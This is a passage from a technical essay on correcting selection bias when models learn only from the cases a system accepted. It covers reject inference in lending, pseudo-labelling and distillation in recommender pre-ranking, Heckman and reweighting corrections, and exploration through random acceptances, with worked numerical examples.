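- *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) is more negative, since training on only right or only wrong answers damaged the model's reasoning.

A failed attempt shows one of many ways to go wrong, which is little help to a model that needs to find a correct solution. A verifier only has to tell failed attempts from successful ones, but it can't learn to do that without seeing both. The same applies to selection models, which have to tell the cases to accept from the cases to reject.

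Checkable labels can still be wrong, so they need checking. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images and trains on the cases it appears to have got wrong. In an audit of 100 such cases, the label was wrong and the model's answer was right in 37. Wrong labels are common among these cases because they were chosen for disagreement between the model and the label. Suppose a model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, the stored labels are right on 95%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 14% of questions, and the label is wrong in about a third of those. Training on the unchecked failures lowered the model's accuracy on a separately labelled test from 87.4% to 80.8%. Training on failures that had passed a check gave accuracy 11.6 points higher than training on the unchecked ones did.

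### Repayment records at other lenders

A bank can sometimes find out whether an applicant it rejected repaid another lender. Credit bureaus collect repayment records from many lenders, so the bank can look for a similar loan the applicant took out at about the same time and use its outcome as the label. Ditrich lists other sources, including registers of insolvencies and seized property, and exchanges of data with other companies.

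Credit bureau records give real outcomes for rejected applicants, but only for those whom another lender accepted. If 400 of 1,000 rejected applicants got a loan elsewhere and 20% of them defaulted, the records would show a default rate of 20%. If half of the other 600 would have defaulted, the true rate for the whole group would be 38%. Those 600 have no label because every lender turned them down, yet the bank's next model will have to score people like them. The other lender's loan may also have had a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, or a smaller sum, which makes it less likely, so its outcome may differ from that of a loan from the bank.

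Barakova, Glennon and Palvia (2013), in *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, studied this practice with a nationally representative sample of American credit bureau records. They found that ignoring rejected applicants made forecasts significantly less accurate (calibration) but had little effect on how well the scores separated good borrowers from bad ones (AUC).

This agrees with Crook and Banasik's finding at the British lender that knowing the overall default rate helped more than knowing each rejected applicant's outcome. It also suggests that bureau data are more useful to a lender that accepts applicants above a fixed chance of repayment than to one that accepts the best 30% of applicants.

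On Monedo's loans, using labels from bureau scores for rejected applicants worked no better than ignoring those applicants. But a bureau score is itself a model's prediction, so this result is only weak evidence about labels from actual repayment records.

### A later-stage model as the teacher

In a recommender, the heavy ranking model scores candidates more accurately than the light pre-ranking model. The ranking model is too slow to score thousands of items while a user waits, but it can score them afterwards on separate machines. The pre-ranking model then trains on those scores, a technique known as knowledge distillation.

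Gu and Sheng tried two versions in their advertising system. One trained the light model to reproduce the heavy model's predicted click rates, using the squared difference between the two models' scores (before conversion to probabilities) as the loss. The other trained it only to put ads in the same order as the ranking stage. Copying the order raised the share of the ranking stage's preferred ads that got through pre-ranking from 64% to 77.2%, and copying the scores raised it to 79.7%. In live tests, copying the order raised the click rate by 6.2% and revenue per thousand displays by 5.1%, while copying the scores raised them by 6.7% and 5.5%.

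The heavy model's scores are good labels for ads like those that users have seen, but its scores for other ads are extrapolations too. In the news app, suppose a heavy model was also trained only on articles in the reader's language and gives the highly relevant foreign article a score of 0.95. Distillation would train the light model to match that high score, even though the reader can't read the article.

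Agreement between the stages can therefore rise without either stage becoming more accurate about unseen items. Live clicks can't show whether accuracy has improved, because the ranking stage still makes the final choice. If both models underrate an ad, no user sees it and the test doesn't record the mistake. A pre-ranking model that predicts the ranking stage's choices also passes on fewer ads that the ranking stage will drop, so clicks should rise even without better accuracy on unseen items. Gu and Sheng trained only on ads that pre-ranking had passed on, so their data also left out the poorest candidates.

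The bias can also build up over time. The light model passes on items that the heavy model already favours, users react to a few of them, and the heavy model trains on those reactions. Gu and Sheng warn that closer agreement between the models may tilt the system towards ads that it already shows often, and they suggest deliberate exploration to counter this. Zhao and colleagues make the same objection to systems that only copy the ranking stage, since that stage receives only the items that pre-ranking selects.

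JD's system still uses the heavy model's order, but corrects it with user reactions before training. Items the user clicked move to the top, followed by items the user saw but didn't click, and then by unshown items. Within each group the heavy model's order stays the same, so the order among unshown items still comes only from that model.

### Two models that label for each other

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DUET*, replaced the heavy teacher with a second copy of the pre-ranking model. Kuaishou uses the system to cut 4,500 candidates to 600. The two models have the same design and differ only in the random numbers they start from. Training works like this:

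1. For an item that the user saw, both models learn from the user's real reaction.
2. For an unshown item, model A's label is model B's current prediction, and model B's label is model A's.
3. An extra penalty grows as the two models' predictions move apart, which stops them from giving each other wildly different labels.
4. After training, Kuaishou puts only the better model into use.

Xiao and colleagues argue that each model can correct the other's mistakes because they see the data differently. This can only be true of mistakes that the models don't share. If model A scores an unshown item at 0.9 and model B scores it at 0.3, A's label pushes A's score down by 0.6 and B's label pushes B's score up by 0.6. The unshown items therefore draw the models together without favouring either one, and the procedure doesn't indicate which score was closer to the truth. If both models ignore language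 and score the foreign article at 0.82, neither corrects the other.

Bringing the models' scores closer together may still be useful. When the log doesn't determine an item's score, the score depends partly on the model's random starting point, and a system that picks the highest scores from thousands of candidates will pick items that scored high by chance. Bringing the scores together reduces the advantage of an item that only one model overrates. This is the benefit one would expect from averaging several models, and it requires no information about unshown items.

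On Kuaishou's own data, DUET had an AUC of 0.688, against 0.673 for the base model. Part of the gain comes from scoring all of a user's candidates together, which lets DUET account for how items affect one another. When the team removed the second model and let a single model label its own unshown items, the lead over chance shrank by 5%, which puts the AUC at about 0.679. That was the largest loss from removing any of three components.

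In a two-week live test, time spent in the main Kuaishou app rose by 0.147% (confidence interval 0.07% to 0.22%), and time spent in the smaller Kuaishou Lite app rose by 0.049%. Changes of this size matter to an app with hundreds of millions of users, but the test measured the effect of the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the mutual labelling contributed.

### Interests predicted by a language model

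A user's history and an item's description can suggest that the two match even if the recommender has never put them together. Bi and colleagues use this in the pre-ranking stage of Taobao's homepage. Their method, Generative Pseudo-Labeling, makes a label for each unshown item as follows:

1. A model that reads pictures and text turns each item into a list of numbers describing its content. The team keeps this model frozen, so that clicks can't influence it. A second model shortens each list to a three-part code, and similar items tend to get similar codes.
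2. A small language model with half a billion parameters reads the codes of the items that a user has clicked or bought and predicts the next one. It produces 32 predictions per user, and more than 98.5% of the predicted codes belong to real items. Bi and colleagues call these items interest anchors.
3. For each item that the system retrieved but didn't show, the method finds the most similar anchor by content. If the similarity is c (on a scale from −1 to 1), the label is 1 / (1 + e^(−c/τ)), where τ is a constant that sets how quickly the label rises with similarity.
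4. Each label gets a confidence weight. The weight is higher if the anchor resembles things the user has chosen before and if the language model gave it a high probability. It is lower for all of a user's items if that user's 32 anchors have little in common, which suggests that the language model was unsure what the user wanted.
5. The pre-ranking model trains on real clicks and weighted labels together.

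If someone has bought a tent and a camping stove, the language model might predict a sleeping bag. An unshown sleeping mat would then get a high label because its description and picture are similar to the sleeping bag's. The method uses the closest anchor instead of the average, so a user's unrelated interest in children's books doesn't lower the mat's label. Using the average gave clearly worse labels.

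The team needs to run the language model only once per user rather than once per item. Processing a day's users takes six hours on 96 graphics processors and doesn't slow down the live system.

The labels depend less on past selection than a ranking model's scores do, but they still depend on it. Bi and colleagues call them unbiased, yet the language model learns only from items that people clicked or bought, and people mostly click what a recommender has shown them. The team drops many examples of the most popular tenth of items, which reduces the influence of popularity but can't reveal an interest that doesn't show up in the user's history. The content descriptions depend least on the log.

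Bi and colleagues compared their method with several others on two weeks of Taobao data, training on the first 13 days and testing on the last day. The hit rate below measures how well a model places the right items in a user's top three.

| How the pre-ranking model was trained | AUC | Hit rate, top three |
|---|---|---|
| Shown items only | 0.710 | 0.486 |
| Distillation from a ranking model | 0.711 | 0.494 |
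| UECF, the best earlier method | 0.725 | 0.522 |
| Generative Pseudo-Labeling | 0.730 | 0.525 |
| The same, without confidence weights | 0.722 | 0.522 |
| The same, without real clicks | 0.624 | 0.369 |

UECF trains a model to represent shown and unshown items similarly. Distillation gained almost nothing in this comparison, where the teacher had little to add because the team had trained it on shown items only.

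The bottom row shows how rough the generated labels are. Labels generated for shown items had an AUC of 0.63 against the real clicks, well below the 0.71 of a model trained on clicks alone. The labels still improved that model, presumably because their errors differ from its own. A larger language model with seven billion parameters gave slightly better labels and a final AUC of 0.735, but required more than 17 times the computation.

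All of these scores come from items that users saw, because only those items have clicks. They show that the labels for unshown items made the model better at ranking shown ones, which is useful but not the purpose of the labels. A model could improve on this test and still be wrong about most of the roughly 8,000 candidates that a pre-ranking stage may have to score.

The live test is the main evidence, because a changed pre-ranking model changes which items people see and react to. For two weeks, Bi and colleagues ran the method on a homepage feed with hundreds of millions of daily users. Clicks per display rose by 3.07%, purchases following a click by 2.51% and time spent by 2.16%. If the labels had been promoting unsuitable items, clicks should have fallen.

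Clicks rose more for items with fewer past views, and the ten biggest categories' share of recommendations fell from 70.8% to 45.9%. Bi and colleagues credit the language model and the content descriptions, but the label formula may also have contributed to the new variety. It gives an unshown item that has nothing in common with any anchor (c = 0) a label of 0.5, far above an ordinary click rate, so the labels raise the scores of unshown items as a group, though the small confidence weights limit this effect.

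## Correcting for selection without labels for the discarded cases

Even without labels, the features of discarded cases show which kinds of candidate the operator turned away and how often. Reweighting and Heckman's model use this information to correct what a model learns from the selected cases. Worst-case training gives each discarded case a range of possible outcomes and aims to fit a model that does reasonably well anywhere in that range.

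### Reweighting the selected cases

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender, 600 with long credit histories and 400 with short ones. The lender approves 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, so it ends up with 540 and 40 borrowers. People with short histories make up 40% of applicants but only 7% of borrowers. Reweighting restores the original mix by counting those 40 people more heavily.

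The right weight undoes the effect of selection, which multiplies the share of each kind of case by P(s = 1 | x, y) / P(s = 1). If outcomes are missing at random, P(s = 1 | x, y) is the same as P(s = 1 | x), so the weight is

w(x) = P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x) If training multiplies each selected case's loss by w(x), the weighted average loss matches, in expectation, the average over everyone. The operator has to estimate P(s = 1 | x) with a second model that predicts its own past decisions, and this is where the discarded cases come in.

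In the example, P(s = 1) is 0.58. Each borrower with a long history gets a weight of 0.58 / 0.9 = 0.64, and each with a short history gets 0.58 / 0.1 = 5.8. The 540 borrowers then count as 348 and the 40 as 232, which restores the 60:40 mix. If 80% of people with long histories and 90% of those with short ones would repay, the true repayment rate among applicants is 84%. The unweighted average over borrowers is 80.7%, and the weighted average is 84%.

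Weighting makes the estimates noisier, because 40 people now have 40% of the total weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is 214 here, so the 580 weighted borrowers provide about as much information as 214 applicants chosen at random.

The loss can be much larger. The German bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers who applied but only 6.5% of new ones. Bücker calculates that one borrower has to represent 307 applicants, and that the 4,000 borrowers have an effective sample size of 342. Dropping the new customers raises it to about 1,950, but the bank knows least about these customers.

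Whether reweighting is worth the added noise depends on the model. A model of the right form needs no correction, so reweighting only makes its estimates less precise. Banasik and Crook point out that reweighting can help a model of the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, by making the line fit best near the marginal applicants.

On the British data, reweighting lowered AUC from 0.782 to 0.736 when only the best fifth of applicants were treated as accepted, and from 0.793 to 0.708 when the best two fifths were. In the first of these tests, the model of the lender's decisions gave 4,641 applicants a chance of acceptance of about 10% or less. Only 37 of them counted as accepted, so each had to represent about 125 people. Of those 37, 84% repaid, compared with 61% of everyone treated as rejected, so the heavily weighted applicants were poor guides to the rest. On Monedo's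 loans, reweighting did barely better than no correction.

### Applicants with no chance of selection

If the lender had approved nobody with a short history, the weight for that group would be 0.58 / 0, and there would be no borrower to apply it to.

LendingClub was in this position. Mansouri assembled 390,644 of its applications from 2012, of which 53,367 became loans with known outcomes. No loans came from the 180,903 applications (46%) with credit scores below 660, the company's minimum, or from the 23,097 with no usable score. Even perfect weights could only make the loans represent the other 186,644 applications, less than half of the total.

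The problem may not show up in software, because a logistic regression that predicts approval never returns a probability of exactly zero. The calculation runs normally and may put large weights on borrowers who only just cleared 660, who then stand in for people with scores of 550. Mansouri sets a floor of 2% on the estimated chance of approval. This limits the weights but can't supply the missing outcomes, so the estimates for all applicants rely on extrapolation.

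### Heckman's model

Reweighting assumes that outcomes are missing at random. Heckman's model is meant for lenders who also acted on something unrecorded. It uses two equations:

Outcome: y* = β·x + ε₁

Selection: a* = θ·z + ε₂

Here y* measures how good the candidate is on a continuous scale, and the operator selects the candidate if a* is at least zero. The recorded features are x and z, and the errors ε₁ and ε₂ cover everything else. The model assumes that the errors follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If a loan officer's private impressions influence decisions and are often right, ρ is positive.

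Among selected cases, the average outcome is then

E[y* | x, z, selected] = β·x + ρσ λ(θ·z), where λ(t) = φ(t) / Φ(t)

Here σ is the standard deviation of ε₁, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at t, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of t. λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is large for people who were unlikely to be approved. It is 0.05 for someone with a 98% chance of approval, 0.80 for a 50% chance and 2.42 for a 2% chance. Someone approved despite a 2% chance probably had something unrecorded in their favour, which also made them more likely to repay if ρ is positive.

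Heckman's procedure has two steps:

1. The lender fits the selection equation to all applicants and calculates λ for each accepted one.
2. It fits the outcome equation to the accepted applicants, with λ as an extra feature. The weight on λ estimates ρσ, and the lender scores new applicants with β·x alone.

For yes-or-no outcomes, lenders can use a bivariate probit, which fits both equations together.

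The selection equation needs at least one variable that affects approval but has no effect of its own on repayment. Without one, λ is a function of only the features already in x. That function is nearly linear over much of its range, so its effect is hard to separate from that of β·x in training, and the correction depends entirely on the bell-curve assumption. The loan officer's identity could serve as the extra variable if the bank assigns applications at random and some officers are stricter than others.

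The method also needs past decisions to be partly unpredictable. If a bank always followed its scorecard, the selection equation would fit perfectly and ε₂ would be zero for everyone, so there would be no error for ρ to describe. Banasik and Crook show that the correction then can't help, even if the new model is biased because it lacks a feature the old scorecard used. Reweighting also fails, because everyone the bank accepted had a 100% chance of acceptance and everyone it rejected had none. Both methods can therefore do little when past selection can be predicted accurately.

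In Banasik and Crook's British test, the bivariate probit and an ordinary probit both had an AUC of 0.784 when the best fifth counted as accepted. The estimated correlation between the errors was −0.03, and it was never significantly different from zero in the other groups. This isn't surprising, because Banasik and Crook created the acceptance rule from recorded features, so no loan officer's private knowledge affected who was accepted. Combining the bivariate probit with reweighting was worse. The estimated correlation was −0.99, and the model classified 56.8% of applicants correctly, compared with 66.6% for approving everyone. On Monedo's loans, the two-step version gained almost nothing and the bivariate probit did much worse than no correction.

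### Heckman's model in search

When a search engine shows only its top results, users can't click the documents below them, so weights can't correct for the missing documents. Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems*, used Heckman's method instead. Their selection equation predicts whether the engine showed a document, and their outcome equation predicts whether the user clicked it. They tested the method with simulated clicks on Yahoo search data in which experts had judged every document.

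When users' attention fell off slowly down the page, the method ranked documents better than a standard correction for position, which gives more weight to clicks on lower results. When attention fell off steeply, it no longer did better on the smaller of two datasets. It was also less affected than the standard correction by clicks on irrelevant documents.

Two choices by Ovaisi and colleagues are reasons for caution. They used the same features in both equations, so the correction had no extra variable to rely on. They also ranked documents by the whole fitted formula, including λ, although that formula predicts clicks for documents the engine chose to show and only the β·x part applies to any document.

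A later test by Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Top-k Learning to Rank with Causal Likelihood Decomposition*, was less favourable. They simulated an engine that shows five results. The scores below measure how relevant the top result is, and the best possible score is 1.

| Training method | Yahoo data | WEB10K data |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks with no correction | 0.606 | 0.383 |
| Heckman's method | 0.608 | 0.350 |
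| Weights for position on the page | 0.650 | 0.413 |
| Selection and relevance fitted together | 0.661 | 0.434 |
| Expert labels for every document | 0.666 | 0.455 |

Heckman's method was at a disadvantage because its model was linear while the uncorrected one was a neural network. But Zhao and colleagues' method, in the fourth row, is also linear. It fits both equations at once and corrects for position, using the exact position weights that generated the simulated clicks. Zhao and colleagues also tuned the correlation between the errors by hand, between 0.05 and 0.30, rather than estimating it from the clicks.

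### Shadow variables

Another way to measure unrecorded selection is to use a shadow variable, which is a feature that predicts the outcome but had no influence on the decision. Heckman's extra variable instead influences the decision but not the outcome.

Suppose a bank's form has a box that nobody at the bank ever looked at. Among borrowers, 60% of those who repaid and 20% of those who defaulted had ticked it. Because the box played no part in the decisions, the same percentages should apply to rejected applicants who would have repaid or defaulted. The bank can then calculate the share g of rejected applicants who would have repaid, even though it never lent to them. If 30% of them ticked the box, then 0.6g + 0.2(1 − g) = 0.3, so g is 25%.

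This works badly if the box barely predicts repayment. Suppose the two percentages are 41% and 40%. Then g is 50% if 40.5% of the rejected applicants ticked the box, but 25% if 40.25% did. With the German bank's 5,780 rejected applicants, chance alone would often change the share who ticked the box by more than 0.25 percentage points.

The earlier analysis of that bank's data used months at the current address as its shadow variable because this had the weakest connection with acceptance. Bücker found that it also had hardly any connection with default. Its test statistic was 0.33, whereas a useless variable averages 1 and the usual minimum is 10.

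The earlier analysis estimated that, among applicants with identical records, the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for those who would repay than for those who would default. Bücker's 95% range runs from 1.6 to about 630,000, so the right correction could be almost nothing or enormous. That range is only a rough guide, because the usual calculation is unreliable with such a weak variable. At the 99% level it has no lower limit, so the data can't rule out that the bank favoured people who would default.

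None of the other 12 characteristics was suitable. Only the credit bureau score predicted default well enough, but it was also one of the strongest influences on acceptance. At LendingClub in 2014, the credit score affected funding about five times as strongly as it predicted repayment.

Bücker proves that this is to be expected. A scorecard built to predict default uses any characteristic that helps it do so, and that characteristic then influences the decision. The exception is a characteristic whose effect on default the scorecard can't represent. For example, a scorecard that only adds up weighted features can't capture a risk that is high for both the youngest and the oldest applicants. In Bücker's simulation, a characteristic was unusable if the scorecard could represent any part of its effect.

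A lender can instead assume a limit on how much unrecorded information affected its decisions. Bücker tried this with the bank's existing customers. Nine scorecard weights were statistically significant when estimated for accepted applicants, but three of them were no longer significant when estimated for all existing customers who had applied. When Bücker also allowed good applicants to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as bad ones with the same record, only the weight for the worst credit bureau class still had a clear sign at the 95% level.

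### Training for the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues, who also prove that retraining on accepted cases can lead far from the right model, build a limit of this kind into training. The lender gives each rejected applicant a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the chance of repayment. Let ℓ₁ be the model's loss if the applicant repays and ℓ₀ its loss if the applicant defaults. If the true chance of repayment is p, the expected loss is

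ℓ₀ + p(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)

This is a straight line in p, so the worst case is always at l or u. Valdrighi and colleagues replace the worst case with a smooth formula that is never below it:

ℓ₀ + log(e^(l(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)) + e^(u(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)))

The lender trains on this formula for rejected applicants and on the ordinary loss for accepted ones.

"Worst case" here means the largest prediction error, not the worst assumption about the applicant. For someone with limits of 10% and 50%, the formula is lowest at a score of about 0.33, a little above the middle of the range. With limits of 0% and 100%, it is lowest at 0.5. The effect is much like adding a soft label near the middle of the range. A lender that requires a 90% chance of repayment would still reject someone scored at 0.5. The formula would work badly for a recommender whose items usually have a click rate of a few per cent, because training would push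 the least familiar items towards 0.5, above nearly everything else.

To set the limits, Valdrighi and colleagues assume a maximum rate at which the chance of repayment can change with the features. If 80% of LendingClub's borrowers with scores of 660 repaid, and the repayment rate can change by at most half a percentage point for each point of credit score, the range is 70% to 90% for an applicant with a score of 640 and 25% to 100% for one with 550. Mansouri, who aims to evaluate models, instead limits how much the odds of repayment can differ between similar accepted and rejected applicants. If 90% of the accepted applicants repaid and the odds can differ by a factor of two, the range for the rejected ones is 82% to 95%. This method works directly only where the lender accepted some similar applicants.

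The guarantee compares the resulting model with the one the lender would get if it knew every outcome. For logistic regression, the distance between their weights after one round of training is at most

(R / γ) × E[(1 − s)(u − l)]

R is the maximum length of an applicant's feature vector, and γ measures how sharply the loss rises around its minimum. The last factor is the average width of the ranges over all applicants, counting accepted applicants' ranges as zero. If the lender rejects 80% of applicants and their ranges are 0.1 wide on average, this factor is 0.08. If the lender knows nothing about the rejected applicants, their ranges are 1 wide and the factor is 0.8. The guarantee is then ten times looser and may allow models that make very different decisions.

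Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lender that retrained 400 times, with 100,000 applicants in each round. The ranges narrowed to an average width of 0.08, and the method came closer to the model trained on every outcome than any competing method did. But the simulated applicants differed only in credit score and racial group, and repayment changed smoothly with the score. With Monedo's 2,409 features, a rejected applicant could be far from every accepted one, and many ranges might be too wide to be useful.

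The simulated lender also knew the true limit on how fast repayment could change. Setting this limit 50% too high or too low made almost no difference to the final loss. But a real lender that uses a strict threshold can't learn the limit from accepted cases, because the limit has to hold among the people the lender rejected. In a further test, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated the limit from a small group of applicants whom the lender accepted at random.

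## Accepting some low-scoring cases to see how they turn out

Reweighting, guessed labels and worst-case training are attempts to make up for outcomes that the operator never recorded. The operator can also record some of these outcomes by accepting a few cases that its model would reject. Each acceptance has a downside, but accepting none also has one, which grows as the operator keeps retraining on its own selections.

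### What repeated retraining does

Valdrighi and colleagues use a small example to prove how far retraining can go wrong. A lender has two kinds of applicant, x = 1 (10% of them) and x = −1 (90%), and all of them would repay. The lender's model predicts that an applicant will repay with probability σ(θx), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) and the model's only weight, θ, can be anything from 0 to a maximum B. The lender accepts anyone whose predicted probability is at least 50%, which means θx ≥ 0.

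If the lender knew everyone's outcome, the average loss would be

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ))

The slope of this loss is σ(θ) − 0.1. Since σ(θ) is at least 0.5 when θ is 0 or more, the loss rises with θ, and the best weight is 0. Both kinds of applicant then score exactly 50%, and the lender accepts everyone.

Now suppose the lender starts with a small positive weight θ. It rejects everyone with x = −1, so its records contain only people with x = 1, all of whom repaid. The loss on these records is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ grows, so training raises θ to B. If B is 5, the model gives the rejected 90% of applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying. The lender selects the same people in the next round, so θ stays at B.

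The example is artificial, because the model has no constant term and so can't represent a population in which everyone repays. But it shows that a lender could turn away nine out of ten good customers and see little sign of it, because every loan it makes is repaid and the model predicts this with 99.3% confidence.

If a model scores a good kind of candidate too low, the operator accepts none of them, so the mistake stays. If it scores a bad kind too high, the operator accepts some, sees them fail and corrects the next model, but the correction may not last. Suppose the news app shows foreign articles, readers ignore them, and the next model learns to score them low. The app then stops showing them, so the next log contains none, and a model trained only on that log may score them too high again.

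Keeping older logs would solve the news app's problem, because they include foreign articles that readers ignored. But older logs don't help when the earlier rounds selected much the same cases. In Valdrighi and colleagues' simulation of a lender, training on accepted applicants from the last three rounds gave almost the same result as training on those from the last round alone.

An ordinary live test can also fail to reveal the loop. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide for engineers, gives the example of an app store with a new system that scores each app by its history with a given search. In tests the new system behaves almost exactly like the old one, so the team launches it. The team then notices that no new apps appear, because an app needs a history to be shown and can't get one without being shown.

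Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, simulated a bank that retrains its model on the outcomes of the customers it accepts. They used three sets of loan data, from Taiwan, the Chinese lender PPDai and LendingClub. The bank started with a random group of 6,000 to 60,000 customers. In each round it drew a new random group of applicants, accepted those its model expected to repay, added their outcomes to its records and retrained the model. For comparison, a second model received the outcomes of everyone in each group.

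The bank's model became slightly less accurate in nearly every test, but its recall, the share of repaying customers that it correctly identified, rose steadily. Scarone and Baeza-Yates attribute the rise to the bank's records, which leave out good applicants whom it rejects. The number of known mistaken rejections therefore stays fixed while the number of known successes grows.

For example, suppose the first 10,000 customers include 5,000 who repay and 5,000 who default, and the model would accept 4,500 of the first group and 1,500 of the second. Its recall is 90%, and it rejects 70% of the defaulters. The bank then uses the model to accept another 6,000 people, of whom 4,500 repay and 1,500 default. Although the model hasn't changed, its recall in the bank's records is now 94.7%, and the share of defaulters it rejects has fallen to 54%.

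Accuracy fell everywhere except on LendingClub's loans, where the bank's model was already about 97% accurate. Real default models are much less accurate than that, so some of the features were probably recorded after the loans were made. I wouldn't put much weight on that exception.

*The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) ran several reject inference methods through a retraining cycle on the same three sources of data. Accuracy improved, but the ability to screen out defaulters collapsed. This can happen because few accepted customers default. At the German bank, a model that predicted every borrower would repay would be 95.8% accurate on the bank's records without identifying any defaulters.

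They then let the lender approve a fraction of the applicants it would have rejected. Accuracy was highest with no exploration, but exploration improved the lender's ability to screen out defaulters. Exploration rates of 2% to 5% were enough to reveal how severe the loop was, at almost no cost. The cost would probably be higher for a real lender, because these datasets describe people who had already received credit, and applicants whom a lender really rejected are likely to be worse risks.

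### How to draw the sample

Exploration can fix the two-kinds example, but only if the lender records how likely each person was to be selected. Suppose it accepts a random 1% of the applicants with x = −1. They all repay, but they are so few that ordinary training still gives a weight of 2.4 (if B allows it), and the lender still rejects everyone else with x = −1. Exploring 5% lowers the weight to 0.8, but the decisions stay the same. If the lender explores 1% and counts each explored applicant 100 times, because each had a 1 in 100 chance of selection, the weight is 0 and the lender accepts everyone.

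This is the reweighting used earlier, except that the lender doesn't have to estimate the chance of selection from its past decisions, because it chose that chance itself. Google applies the same rule to any sampled data, so an example kept with a probability of 30% gets a weight of 10/3.

The simplest design is a uniform draw, which gives every rejected case the same chance of being accepted. A draw by score band gives some scores a higher chance than others. Suppose a lender rejects 7,000 applicants a month and can afford to lend to 350 of them as an experiment. The default rates below are invented, and the lender wouldn't know them in advance.

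| Rejected applicants | Number | Share who would default | Loans in a uniform draw | Loans in a draw by band | Weight of each loan in the draw by band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 2,000 | 45% | 100 | 200 | 10 |
| Middle scores | 2,500 | 65% | 125 | 100 | 25 |
| Lowest scores | 2,500 | 85% | 125 | 50 | 50 |

The uniform draw would lead to about 233 defaults and the draw by band to about 198. However, the draw by band estimates the lowest band's default rate less precisely, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points instead of 3. That loss of precision seems acceptable for a lender that only wants to know whether to lower its threshold a little, but not for a recommender whose main problem is terrible items with high scores.

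The draw by band would also mislead without the weights, because its raw default rate is 56%, while the rate among all rejected applicants is 66%. Weighting each loan recovers the 66%.

The operator can also explore where its model is most uncertain. One way is to train, say, 20 models on different random resamples of the data and give each rejected applicant a chance of acceptance equal to the share of models that would accept them. This accepts few applicants who are very unlikely to turn out well. But an applicant whom all 20 models reject has no chance of selection, so overlap fails for these applicants, even though the models may all be making the same mistake. Giving every applicant at least a 1% chance fixes this while adding few acceptances.

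Exploration can also target groups for which the operator has few records. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) treat hiring as a contextual bandit problem, a series of choices in which each choice also provides information. An employer has to balance hiring from groups with a proven record against hiring from under-represented groups to learn how good their members are.

The operator should select cases at random within whichever design it uses. If a loan officer picks the 350 most promising rejects by hand, their outcomes will mostly measure the loan officer's judgement.

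### Random traffic at Pinterest and in spam filters

Pinterest, a site where people save and share images, ran into the loop with its feature that suggests images related to the one a person is viewing. Liu, Rogers and colleagues (2017) report in *Related Pins at Pinterest* that the feature's first trained ranking model raised the rate at which people saved and clicked on the suggestions by more than 30%. That model learned from logs collected when a simpler system chose about 1,000 candidates per image and no trained model ranked them.

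Over the following months, the logs increasingly contained only images that the new model had ranked highly. When the team trained a model with the same features on the latest logs, it couldn't beat the one already in use. Newer data normally helps, so the team suspected that the training images no longer resembled the ones the model had to rank.

Pinterest then showed a random sample of the candidates, in random order, on a small percentage of requests. The random order also removed the advantage that images near the top of the page get. Each user saw unranked results on only a few of their requests, so nobody's experience suffered much. Models trained on this small share of traffic did better than models trained on the much larger ordinary logs. Liu and colleagues don't report how much better, or exactly how much traffic they used.

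The random sample covered only the 1,000 images that an earlier stage had retrieved, so the ranking model could learn from it about poor candidates among those images but not about the billions of others. Pinterest had a related problem whenever it added a new source of candidates, because the ranking model had never trained on them and might rank them badly. A poor test result could then mean either that the source was bad or that the model lacked training on its candidates. The team solved this by including the new candidates in its data collection for a while, then testing a retrained model.

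For filters such as those that block spam, Google recommends holding out a random 1% of all traffic and delivering it whatever the filter's score. The held-out messages become clean training data. A filter that blocks 75% of bad messages would still block at least 74%, because 99% of 75% is 74.25%. The only extra bad messages delivered are held-out ones that the filter would have blocked.

Google warns that the hold-out becomes less practical once a filter blocks 95% or more of spam. The better the filter, the more of the remaining spam comes from the hold-out. With a filter that blocks 75%, a 1% hold-out raises the share of spam that gets through from 25% to 25.75%, an increase of 3%. With one that blocks 95%, the share rises from 5% to 5.95%, an increase of 19%. With one that blocks 99.9%, users would get about 11 times as much spam as without the hold-out.

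To measure a filter rather than train one, Google suggests holding out 0.1% or even 0.001% of messages, and considers 10,000 examples enough for a fairly accurate estimate. At 0.001%, collecting 10,000 examples takes a billion messages, so only very large services can use that rate.

### What Monedo's random loans cost

Lenders pay much more per case. Of the 1,967 loans that Monedo approved at random, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of its ordinary loans. At the ordinary rate, about 770 would have gone bad rather than about 1,300, so the experiment led to roughly 530 extra bad loans.

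Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375 in their profit estimates. If Monedo lost the whole principal on each extra bad loan, the experiment cost at most about $200,000, or about $100 per random loan.

That figure leaves out interest and assumes that bad borrowers repay nothing. The team assumed average interest of 17.33% and a loss of half the money owed on each default. On those assumptions, a borrower owes $440, each default costs $220 compared with full repayment, and the 530 extra defaults cost about $117,000. If bad borrowers repaid nothing, the total including lost interest would be about $233,000.

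The comparison also assumes that Monedo could have lent the same money to ordinary applicants, and that both groups borrowed in similar conditions. If the random loans came on top of its ordinary lending, they should be compared with making no random loans. With the terms the team used, a repaid loan earns $65 and a bad one loses $155, so the random loans would have lost about $158,000.

The other assumption is that these terms match Monedo's, and they probably don't. A lender on these terms loses money once more than about 30% of its loans go bad, and 39% of Monedo's ordinary loans did. The totals are therefore only a guide to the order of magnitude.

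Whether the $117,000 was worth paying depends on what Monedo would otherwise have done. The random loans showed that labelling all rejected applicants as bad would raise the share of bad loans from 23.9% to 31.4%. At $220 per default, a lender that adopted this method without testing it would lose about an extra $16,500 for every 1,000 loans, or more than $117,000 after about 7,000 loans.

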